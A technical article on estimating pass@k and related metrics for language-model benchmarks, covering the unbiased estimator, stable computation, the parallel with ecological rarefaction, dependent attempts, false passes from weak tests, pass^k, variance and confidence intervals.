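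The problem with the plug-in formula is its bias. *QuestA* (2025), which trains reasoning models on partly solved questions, mistakenly gives "excessive variance" as the reason for rejecting it. Chen and colleagues find that the unbiased estimate may have slightly higher variance than the plug-in estimate when the pool is small.

For a single item, the plug-in estimate can have a smaller mean squared error, which combines variance and bias, than the unbiased estimate. In the three-attempt example, the errors are 0.0995 for the plug-in estimate and 0.1042 for the unbiased one. This advantage disappears in a benchmark average, because averaging over items reduces the variance but not the bias, which here has the same sign for every item. With two such items, the unbiased estimate already has the smaller mean squared error, and with a hundred its error is about one-eighth that of the plug-in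 estimate.

The case for the unbiased formula is strongest when results are averaged over many tasks. With very few attempts, a biased method may still do better. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, model how success rates vary across tasks, so that results on one task inform the estimates for others.

### Special cases

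At k = 1 the formula reduces to 1 − (n − c)/n = c/n, the ordinary success rate. The plug-in estimate is also c/n, because a single draw cannot repeat an attempt.

When k = n, the estimate is 0 if every attempt failed and 1 otherwise, so its average over items is the pool ceiling, the fraction of items with at least one successful attempt. The estimate is still unbiased because it equals 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the true pass@n.

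The estimate can reach 1 well before k = n. With three successes in ten attempts, there are seven failures, so every subset of eight contains a success and the estimate at k = 8 is 1. If p were 0.3, the true pass@8 would be 0.942. For an item with exactly one success, the estimate is k/n, because that fraction of the size-k subsets contains the successful attempt. The estimate therefore rises linearly from 1/n at k = 1 to 1 at k = n.

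When n is much larger than k, sampling attempts with or without replacement gives nearly the same estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows this by writing the ratio of binomial coefficients as a product of k factors, each of which approaches 1 − c/n as n grows. With 50 successes in 200 attempts and k = 10, the unbiased estimate is 0.948 and the plug-in estimate is 0.944. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses these numbers to illustrate the unbiased formula but reports a result of about 0.94, which is closer to the plug-in value.

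### Computing it safely

Binomial coefficients can exceed the largest number that double-precision arithmetic can store, roughly 1.8 × 10^308. C(200, 100) is only about 9 × 10^58, but C(2000, 1000) is about 2 × 10^600. The scorio library computes the estimator's two coefficients as floating-point numbers and then divides them. This works for pools of a few hundred attempts but fails for much larger pools at large k, even though the ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

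Cancelling the factorials first avoids the problem:

C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n).

The product has c factors, one for each success. For ten attempts, three successes and k = 5, they are 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, and their product is again 1/12. Chen and colleagues published a short script that evaluates a product term by term, and many later benchmarks use the same approach. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design with language models, prints a version with this product. In pseudocode, with a check on the inputs added:

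```
function pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    require 1 ≤ k ≤ n and 0 ≤ c ≤ n
    if n − c < k:
        return 1
    fail = 1
    for i from n − c + 1 to n:
        fail = fail × (1 − k / i)
    return 1 − fail
```

If c = 0, the loop does not run and the function returns 0.

Without a check that k is no larger than n, the estimator can return a perfect score for an item that the model never solved. The function printed in *HLS-Eval* lacks this check, although the paper says that n should normally be at least k. For an item with ten attempts, no successes and k = 20, n − c < k is true, so the function returns 1. The scorio library stops with an error instead.

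*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends adding logarithms and taking the exponential of the sum. This is also stable, but the code must handle the case n − c < k separately because one of the terms would otherwise be the logarithm of zero.

### The same formula in ecology

A larger collection of animals usually contains more species, simply because it contains more animals. Ecologists who want to compare two collections of different sizes therefore ask how many species a smaller random sample from the larger one would contain. They call this *rarefaction*. Hurlbert (1971), in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, gave the expected number of species in a sample of n individuals as the sum, over all species i, of

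1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n)/C(N, n),

where N is the number of individuals in the collection and Nᵢ the number that belong to species i. Hurlbert's N corresponds to the pool size, Nᵢ to an item's success count and n to the budget k. Finding a species in the sample corresponds to solving an item, and dividing the sum by the number of items gives the pass@k estimate.

Hurlbert also gave a version for sampling with replacement, and illustrated the difference with an animal that meets n individuals at random in a community. If the animal eats each individual it meets, it cannot meet the same one twice, and the formula above gives the expected number of species it encounters. If it eats none of them, it may meet some again, and each species contributes 1 − (1 − Nᵢ/N)^n to the expected number, which has the form of the plug-in estimate. In one of Hurlbert's hypothetical collections, with 100 species of ten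 individuals each, a sample of 100 individuals contains 65.3 species on average without replacement and 63.4 with replacement.

Hurlbert was criticizing an earlier rarefaction method by Howard Sanders, which gave 100 species for the same sample. Sanders's method overestimated the expected number of species by 12% to 53% in four of the five hypothetical collections.

Ecologists also treat the formula as an estimate for the wider community that a collection came from. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2013) calls it a minimum-variance unbiased estimator of the expected number of species in a new sample, citing Hurlbert and a 1977 paper by Smith and Grassle. That expected number is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^m over all species, where pᵢ is the share of the community belonging to species i and m is the sample size, so the target also has the same form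 as pass@k.

Rarefaction was designed to compare collections of unequal size, and evaluators can use it to compare models with different numbers of attempts. Hurlbert's example compares a collection of 70 species among 1,013 individuals with one of 65 species among 780, by first calculating how many species 780 individuals from the larger collection would contain. Similarly, an evaluator with 200 attempts per item for one model and 50 for another can compare them at k = 50 or below, where both estimates are unbiased. Hurlbert recommended comparing whole curves, because one collection can have more species than another at a small sample size and fewer at a large one. The same problem arises when the pass@k curves of a base model and a model trained with reinforcement learning cross.

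The data arise differently in the two settings. Each animal belongs to one species, so the counts Nᵢ add up to N. In a HumanEval evaluation, each item has its own pool, and every attempt on every item could succeed. A program that runs on many items is more like a trap that may catch several species. Colwell and colleagues (2004, *Ecology*) distinguish rarefaction by individuals from rarefaction by whole samples, such as traps. Subset counting also gives the expected number of species for whole samples, if we replace the number of individuals of each species with the number of traps that caught it. But the species in one trap arrive together, as one program's successes do, and this affects how much the total varies between subsets.

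## Dependent attempts and faulty tests

The pass@k formula assumes that attempts at an item are independent and have the same success rate. Attempts are not independent when a system retries after reading an error message. Using pass@k to measure ability also assumes that programs that pass the tests are correct, but weak tests let wrong programs pass.

### When one attempt affects another

Subset counting works because every set of k attempts has the same chance of containing a success. Suppose instead that a system solves an item on its first try with probability 0.2 and, if that fails, reads the error message and succeeds on its second try with probability 0.5. It solves the item within two tries with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. It makes 1.8 tries on average, so about a third of all logged tries succeed. Putting that third into the pass@k formula would overstate the system's chance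 of solving the item in one try and understate its chance within two.

Letting the results decide when to stop sampling biases the estimate even when the attempts are independent. If an evaluator samples an item with p = 0.1 until something passes, there is always one success in n attempts, and c/n averages 0.26 because a lucky first attempt counts as a success rate of 100%. The bias is smaller if the evaluator runs ten attempts and adds ten more only if all of them fail. With p = 0.05, c/n then averages 0.065. The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes n is fixed in advance, but here it depends on the results.

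The evaluator can still report the arrival-order count, which is the observed number of items solved within the first k attempts. If attempts on each item continue until one succeeds or they reach a common limit, the record contains this count for every k up to the limit. SwiftSolve's score is a count of this kind. However, the evaluator can't reduce the noise in an arrival-order count by averaging over other orders of the attempts.

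Shared storage can also link attempts. Suppose a service saves its answer to a prompt and returns the same answer whenever the prompt recurs. Ten attempts are then ten copies of one program, and the estimate is either 0 or 1 at every k. For an item with p = 0.3, the estimate at k = 10 averages 0.3, whereas ten independent attempts would give 0.97. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem, because it reuses the computation for the prompt but still draws a new answer. Agents can also leave files behind, so a later attempt may start from an earlier one's half-finished repair. *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; not the paper by Le Bronnec and colleagues with the same main title) points out that evaluators must reset these side effects between runs.

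Equipment failures can affect several attempts at once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks with 20 trials each, counts system errors as failed trials. That is reasonable for measuring a service, but an outage during one task's trials would make many of them fail together.

Attempts may also be independent but have different success rates. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Such differences can affect pass@k. If an item has a success rate of 0.1 on half the machines and 0.9 on the other half, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time when each runs on a separately chosen random machine, but only 70% of the time when all five run on the same randomly chosen machine.

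An agent's steps within one run always depend on each other, but whole runs can be independent if each starts from a clean environment, so each run then counts as one attempt. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared three ways to spend two dollars per problem on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site: independently drawn programs, a single agent run with a terminal for testing and debugging, and three independent agent runs with a third of the money each. They plotted the cumulative number of problems solved against both cost and the number of model calls. The independent programs solved more problems at every budget.

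Dong and Shigida also show that, when attempts are independent and the budget is large enough, the best method is the one with the highest value of −ln(1 − p) divided by the cost of an attempt, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. For example, a 60-cent agent run that succeeds 60% of the time is worse value than 5-cent attempts that each succeed 10% of the time, because twelve of those attempts cost the same and have a 72% chance of at least one success. However, an agent's tools matter more for repairing a large repository than for solving self-contained contest problems.

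### Test cases counted as attempts

Jiang and colleagues describe a more basic mistake, in which software sets n to the number of unit tests run on a single program and c to the number of tests it passes. A program that passes four of ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 0.976, and one that passes two of five gets 1. Both programs are failures, since an attempt succeeds only if it passes every test. When applied to tests, the formula instead gives the probability that the program passes at least one of five randomly chosen tests.

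To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents making eight attempts at each of ten tasks, 240 attempts in all. An attempt counted as successful if it passed at least 95% of its tests. The mistaken calculation gave the agents pass@5 scores of 0.959 to 0.975, while the correct one gave 0.125 to one agent and zero to the other two. On average, the mistake inflated the scores by 0.924.

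These figures depend on how the simulation generated its data, and would be smaller for agents that usually succeed. The paper attributes the mistake to "current practice", but demonstrates it only in the code of its own framework, CodeBench. In its small trial on five real repository tasks, the agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task. On one of the others, it passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour but failed both tests of the requested change. Treating those 646 tests as attempts would give that unsolved task a pass@5 of 1.

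### How false passes accumulate

Let f be the probability that a wrong program passes an item's tests. If the model cannot solve the item at all, every attempt is wrong, and the tests reject all k of them with probability (1 − f)^k. The item therefore counts as solved with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If each incorrect program has an independent 1% chance of passing the tests (f = 0.01), the chance of at least one false pass is 1% at k = 1, 9.6% at k = 10 and 63.4% at k = 100. The results are indistinguishable from those for an item that the model solves correctly in 1% of attempts. If the model cannot solve a fifth of a benchmark's items, false passes on them add 0.2 percentage points to pass@1 and 12.7 points to pass@100.

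That calculation gives every item the same f, which is the worst case for a given average. Suppose instead that one item in ten has f = 0.1 and the rest have perfect tests. The average is still 0.01, but even at k = 100 no more than a tenth of the items can be falsely solved. Real benchmarks seem closer to this uneven case. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a subset of poorly tested tasks caused most of the false passes on two sets of short Python problems.

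On items that the model sometimes solves, false passes barely change the score, but they change what a user receives from a system that stops at the first passing program. Suppose an item has p = 0.05 and f = 0.01, and the tests accept every correct program. Each attempt is correct and accepted with probability 0.05, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. By a result in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), the first accepted program is wrong with probability 0.0095/(0.05 + 0.0095), or 16%, however many attempts came before it. With up to 100 attempts, the measured pass@100 is 99.8%, but the system returns a correct program only 84% of the time.

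*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves an upper bound on this loss. Compared with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, false passes reduce the rate of correct results by at most k times the average f. At f = 0.01, that is at most 1 percentage point for one attempt and 10 for ten. With a small budget, the rate is therefore nearly what a perfect checker would give, but false passes cap it when the budget is large.

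Stroebl and colleagues looked for this ceiling by drawing at least 200 programs per task from models of different strengths. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval tests, then used the much larger HumanEval+ suite to check whether those programs were correct. Weaker models had more false passes, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples. The share of wrong programs among those returned also rose with k, because easy tasks get a passing program within a few attempts and passes on the remaining hard tasks are more likely to be false. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison.

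Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance because they expect one particular error message. More attempts can make up for this as long as some correct programs pass, but not for incorrect programs that pass.

### How often wrong programs pass

The best recent measurements come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python repositories. A system proposes a change to the code, called a patch, and the developers' tests check whether it works. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to help strengthen these tests. It added tests for code that the old ones did not exercise, then generated wrong patches that still passed and wrote tests to catch them. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped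 to fifth place.

One task asked for a change to how Django, a web framework, hands a database password to another program. The password has to be handed over as a string of text. The original test used only a password that was already a string, so 25 patches passed although they failed to convert other kinds of input.

Stronger tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them. Excluding those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, reports a more worrying case from MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. Extended tests revealed apparent false passes, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

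In an earlier study of SWE-bench Verified, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found a lower rate. They ran all the developers' tests in each repository, whereas the benchmark runs only the test files changed with the official fix. On average, 7.8% of the patches from three systems that had passed the benchmark failed the full set of tests. They then generated tests to find patches that behaved differently from the official fixes, inspected 77 of these patches, and estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The rates are lower still for contest problems, which come with tests designed to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found 4 wrong repairs among 216 that had passed but differed from the reference solution, and cites a rate of 6.5% for newly written programs on LiveCodeBench, a contest benchmark.

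All these percentages are shares of *passing* programs that are wrong, whereas f is the share of *wrong* programs that pass, and the two can be very different. In Yu and colleagues' study, the leading agent fails 37.8% of tasks under the stronger tests. The weaker tests had wrongly passed its patches for 16.6% of all tasks, so about 44% of its failures had counted as successes. For this benchmark, f = 0.01 would be optimistic. But the study has only one patch per agent and task, which is not enough to estimate how quickly false passes would build up over many attempts by the same agent.

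### The dispute over pass@k

Even with perfect tests, a high pass@k may be weak evidence that a system is useful. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, compares it to rolling a 20-sided die for one particular number. Each roll succeeds 5% of the time, yet pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker argues that almost anything will look good at some fairly small k, while people who see an agent fail nine times out of ten conclude that it is junk. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) likewise calls the measure "dangerously misleading" for agents that must work unsupervised on the first attempt.

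The defence of pass@k is that it measures what a system could achieve with a reliable checker. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) states that a system that selects one of k answers cannot succeed more often than pass@k, and that it reaches pass@k if it always recognizes a correct answer. A compiler writer with a complete test suite, or a mathematician with a program that checks formal proofs, can discard 99 failures with little effort. Brooker accepts this defence for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. How common such tasks are remains in dispute.

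Without a good checker, pass@k can be much higher than the accuracy of the answer a system selects. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that, on a hard set of geometry problems, increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raised pass@k from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the selected answer went from 37.9% to 38.0%. Code can have the same problem even though programs can be run. Benchmark scores rely on tests that somebody has already written, and Stroebl and colleagues note that deployed systems rarely have human-written tests. Codex-S lost most of its gain from repeated sampling when it had no tests to choose the program.

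Pass@k alone is therefore a poor guide for someone buying an agent, as critics say, but it is still useful for research because it can reveal changes that don't show up in single-attempt scores. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports whole pass@k curves up to k = 256 because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. For deployment decisions, *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting separately how often a correct answer appears, how often the system then selects it, and how often the returned answer is correct.

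### Requiring every attempt to succeed

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work that has to be consistent. For one item it equals p^k, so it falls as k grows. With p = 0.7, the two measures diverge quickly:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.343 |
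| 5 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.028 |

At k = 5, the same agent almost never fails every time and succeeds every time in only one case out of six.

The average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k for a benchmark. On *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had a success rate of 0.61, pass^8 would have been only 2%. The agent must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

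Faulty tests affect pass^k in the opposite way. If one attempt in a hundred produces a wrong program that passes the tests, this will almost never happen k times in a row. But if the tests wrongly reject 1% of correct programs, a model that is always correct has a pass^10 of 0.90 and a pass^100 of 0.37.

The choice of k can also make pass^k misleading. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a pass^100 of only 0.6%, the reverse of the Brooker's die example. Pass^k suits an agent that must handle the same request many times without an error. Someone who makes one request cares about pass@1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* treats pass@1 as central for users because retries of long tasks take time and money.

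A small pool makes estimates of pass^k especially erratic. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, for an agent that succeeded in eight of ten trials, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 0.8, that chance is 17%. With ten trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 can only be 0% for fewer than eight successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine or 100% for ten.

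## Variance from few samples and few items

Even with independent attempts and correct tests, the unbiased estimate is right only on average, and an evaluator usually has just one pool of attempts. The likely error in a single score depends on the number of attempts, the number of items and the budget.

### The variance of one item's estimate

Let h(c) be the estimate 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) for an item with c successes in n attempts. Since c follows a binomial distribution, the variance of the estimate is the average of h(c)² minus the square of the average of h(c):

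Var = Σ h(c)² C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c) − [1 − (1 − p)^k]²,

where the sum runs from c = 0 to n. For three attempts, k = 2 and p = 0.5, this gives 0.1042, the mean squared error found earlier for the unbiased estimate. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, write that pass@k has no closed-form variance, but this formula is exact for any pool size. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives it and notes that it is a special case of the theory of U-statistics, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948.

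An equivalent form explains why large budgets are noisy:

Var = Σ w(r) [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)],

where r runs from 1 to k and w(r) = C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k) is the probability that two random k-attempt subsets share exactly r attempts. The estimate averages over a huge number of subsets, but averaging reduces noise only if the subsets contain different attempts. In a pool of 100, two subsets of ten share one attempt on average and two subsets of 50 share 25. At k = 100 there is only one subset.

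The table applies the formula to an item with p = 0.01 and a pool of 100 attempts. The last column gives the standard deviation of the average over 164 such items, the number of problems in HumanEval.

| k | True pass@k | Standard deviation, one item | Standard deviation, 164 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.222 | 0.198 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.324 | 0.025 |
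| 75 | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.482 | 0.038 |

At k = n, the estimate for each item is either 0 or 1, so its variance is (1 − p)^n [1 − (1 − p)^n]. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a yes-or-no result. For the average over 164 such items, 1.96 standard deviations is about 7 percentage points.

Some papers use a simpler approximation called the delta method, which treats the pass@k curve as a straight line near the true p. It gives a variance of k²p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/n, which falls in proportion to 1/n. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that the exact variance also falls at this rate when k is fixed and n is large. But the approximation underestimates the variance when k is close to n. In the last row of the table, it would give a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.48.

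*MaP* (2025), which studies evaluation during pre-training, uses this approximation and concludes that a pass@k estimate has drastically lower variance than a single attempt, but this can't be true in general. For an item with p = 0.01, a single attempt has a variance of 0.0099, while the pass@100 estimate has a variance of 0.23 with 100 attempts and 0.038 with 400.

The extreme case is judging an item by a single response. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted pass@k on 500 mathematics problems by treating each problem as always solvable if one sampled answer was right and never solvable if it was wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error of these predictions rose from 0.054 at k = 1 to 0.154 at k = 64. A model usually fails a single attempt at a problem on which it has a modest success rate, but its pass@64 on that problem is high.

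### Estimating the error from the same pool

The variance formula depends on the true p, which the evaluator doesn't know. Evaluators usually substitute c/n, but this makes the estimated standard error zero for any item with no successes, even if its p is above zero.

Underestimating the variance is a serious problem for benchmarks with many hard items. With 164 items at p = 0.01 and n = k = 100, about 60 items have no successes and contribute nothing to the estimated variance. The average estimated variance per item is 0.11 instead of 0.23, so an evaluator would report a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points when the true value is 3.8.

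### Noise from attempts and noise from items

So far only the attempts have varied. As the NIST guidance points out, a score that stands for a wider population of items also has error from the choice of items. The law of total variance separates the two effects. If the M items are independent draws from a wider population, the variance of the benchmark score is

(V_items + V_attempts)/M,

where V_items is the variance of the true values 1 − (1 − p)^k from item to item, and V_attempts is the average sampling variance of one item's estimate.

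When the benchmark contains every task of interest, only V_attempts/M applies. For example, a company that wants to know how many of its own 164 recurring tasks an agent can solve can make the error as small as it likes by running enough attempts. When the benchmark is a sample from a wider population, such as Python problems in general, both terms apply. More attempts shrink V_attempts, but reducing V_items/M requires more items.

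Miller works through a case with k = 1 and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. V_items is then 1/12, and V_attempts is 1/6 with one attempt per item. Two attempts per item reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Larger budgets leave more attempt noise. With the same spread of success rates, 164 items and k = 10, the standard errors in percentage points are:

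| Attempts per item | Fixed benchmark | Wider population | Share of the population variance due to attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 52% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 28% |
| 40 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 14% |
| No limit | 0 | 1.5 | 0% |

Going from 10 attempts to 40 cuts the first error by more than half but the second by only a quarter.

Many papers calculate error bars from the spread of the items' estimated scores, dividing their sample variance by M and taking the square root. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does this for pass@k and describes the result as variation across problems, not across repeated generations. The result includes both, because each item's estimated score already contains attempt noise. It is therefore a good standard error for a wider population of items but usually too large for a fixed benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* computes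 its intervals by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 of its outcomes, so it correctly adds no separate term for attempts.

A worse mistake is to treat all the attempts as independent evidence about the population of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The standard error was 0.073 with attempts grouped by task and 0.025 with them treated as 400 independent observations. The second standard error kept shrinking with more attempts on the same 20 tasks, although the evaluator had learned nothing about other tasks.

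Items can also come in related groups. In DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. A coding benchmark that repeats the same problems in several programming languages has a similar structure. The formula also can't correct for a biased choice of items. HumanEval's problems were written by hand, so treating them as a random sample of Python problems is an assumption.

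Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce attempt noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn attempt noise into item noise. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so each rate becomes 0 or 1, and V_items triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

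### How many attempts to draw

A common recommendation is to draw a small multiple of k attempts per problem, where k is the largest budget. *QuestA* uses at least 2k. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest 2k to 4k and calculate how large the error could then be. They drew 128 attempts per problem from WeDLM for budgets up to 32, and 32 from LLaDA for budgets up to 16. Both are diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill in the tokens in any order.

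For each setting, they found the value of p that gives the largest variance and assumed that every item had it. The resulting 95% margins, in percentage points, are:

| Benchmark | Items | n = 128, k = 32 | n = 32, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 974 | ±1.4 | ±2.0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | ±1.9 | ±2.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±3.4 | ±5.0 |
| AIME 2024 or 2025 | 30 | ±7.9 | – |

Real margins should be smaller, since the items in a benchmark don't all have the worst possible p. But these margins cover only attempt noise on a fixed set of problems. Fang and colleagues conclude that 2k to 4k attempts effectively separate their results from sampling noise. That is reasonable for the larger benchmarks but doubtful for AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Their method led the next best by 2.1 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 5.2 on the 2025 problems. Both leads are smaller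 than the worst-case margin for a single score.

The rule has a mathematical basis, because for large k the worst-case standard deviation for one item depends almost entirely on the ratio n/k. It is 0.5 when n = k, about 0.33 when n = 2k and about 0.22 when n = 4k. The standard deviation is highest when p is between about 0.5/k and 0.7/k, so the noisiest items are hard ones that the model solves within k attempts roughly half the time.

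The items with p = 0.01 are close to this worst case at k = 100. Raising the number of attempts per item from 100 to 200 reduces the standard deviation for one item from 0.48 to 0.30, and 400 attempts reduce it to 0.20. For 164 such items, the 95% margin is 7.4 percentage points at n = k, 4.5 at n = 2k, and 3.0 at n = 4k. The advice works here if a margin of 3 points is acceptable.

It works much less well for items with p far below 1/k. With p = 0.001, k = 10 and n = 40 (the full 4k), the true pass@10 is about 1%, but 96% of pools contain no success and give an estimate of zero. The standard deviation for one item is 0.05, which is only 5 percentage points but five times the true pass@10.

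For such items the relative error is about 1/√(Mnp), where Mnp is the expected number of successes in the whole evaluation. With 164 items, 40 attempts each would produce six or seven successes and a relative error of 39%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 successes, or 610 attempts per item, which is 61 times k. An evaluator comparing models on very hard problems should therefore choose the number of attempts based on a target number of successes rather than a multiple of k.

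The rule also holds only for a fixed set of items. Suppose an evaluator can run 4,000 attempts in total at k = 10, wants to describe a wider population of items, and can easily get more of them. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points for 100 items with 40 attempts each, 1.7 for 200 items with 20 each, and 1.4 for 400 items with 10 each. Of these three options, the last has the lowest standard error, and it uses n = k, the fewest attempts per item that allow an unbiased estimate.

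### Intervals at one budget

The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few items or when nearly all of them have the same result. The second case is more common with pass@k, because many items score close to 1 when k is large.

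At k = n each item is either solved or unsolved. If the items are random draws from a population, the number solved follows a binomial distribution, and methods for proportions apply. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains every success rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one and at least a 2.5% chance of a result at least as low. It contains the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions for any number of items. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation and calculates the standard error from each candidate success rate instead of the observed one. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the success rate, often a uniform one, and updates it with the data.

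These are the 95% intervals for a benchmark of 20 items:

| Method | 18 of 20 solved | 20 of 20 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The normal approximation gives an interval that extends above 100% in the first case and has zero width in the second. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed both failures on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions. They then simulated 80,000 small evaluations, with 3 to 100 questions each, to compare the intervals with the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals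 did well even for small samples, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

This test somewhat favored the Bayesian method, since the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the method's coverage was generally still no worse than that of the normal approximation. The Wilson interval doesn't require a prior and is as easy to calculate as the normal interval, so there is little reason to prefer the normal interval for a simple proportion.

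Binomial intervals for pass@k are too wide when the goal is to measure performance only on the benchmark's own items. If a model always solves 82 of 164 items and never solves the others, it will score 50% in every evaluation, but the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Binomial intervals also don't apply to the average when k is smaller than n, the number of samples per item, because items can then have fractional scores. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) presents an alternative interval for averages of values between 0 and 1, which doesn't require a large sample.

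For a single item, the Clopper–Pearson interval works at every k. The evaluator calculates the 95% interval for p from c successes in n attempts, then puts both ends into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is valid because pass@k always rises with p. If all n attempts fail, the interval for pass@k runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(k/n). The upper end is 97.5% when n = k, 84% when n = 2k and 60% when n = 4k, and it falls below 10% only when n is about 35k. Sampling n = 4k attempts per item may be enough for a benchmark average, but it can't show that the model is unable to solve a particular item.

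These single-item intervals don't combine into a useful interval for the benchmark, because averaging their lower ends and their upper ends would treat every item as if it had its most extreme error in the same direction.

### The Bayesian alternative

Hariri and colleagues propose ranking models by average success rate instead of pass@k, with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty. They put a separate uniform prior on each item's success rate p. After c successes in n attempts, the estimate of p is m = (c + 1)/(n + 2), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 3). The benchmark score is the average of the estimates for all M items, and its variance is the sum of the item variances divided by M², so no resampling is necessary. The method can handle partial credit by giving each type of answer a weight, and it can use results from an earlier version of a model as the prior.

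The first test of the Bayesian ranking used 11 simulated models with known success rates on 30 questions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, measured how closely the ranking after each of 80 trials matched the true ranking. The Bayesian ranking approached the true ranking faster than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. Models with similar success rates were still hard to rank. For two models with average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, the ranking was right 84% of the time after 80 trials and needed about 200 trials to reach 95%.

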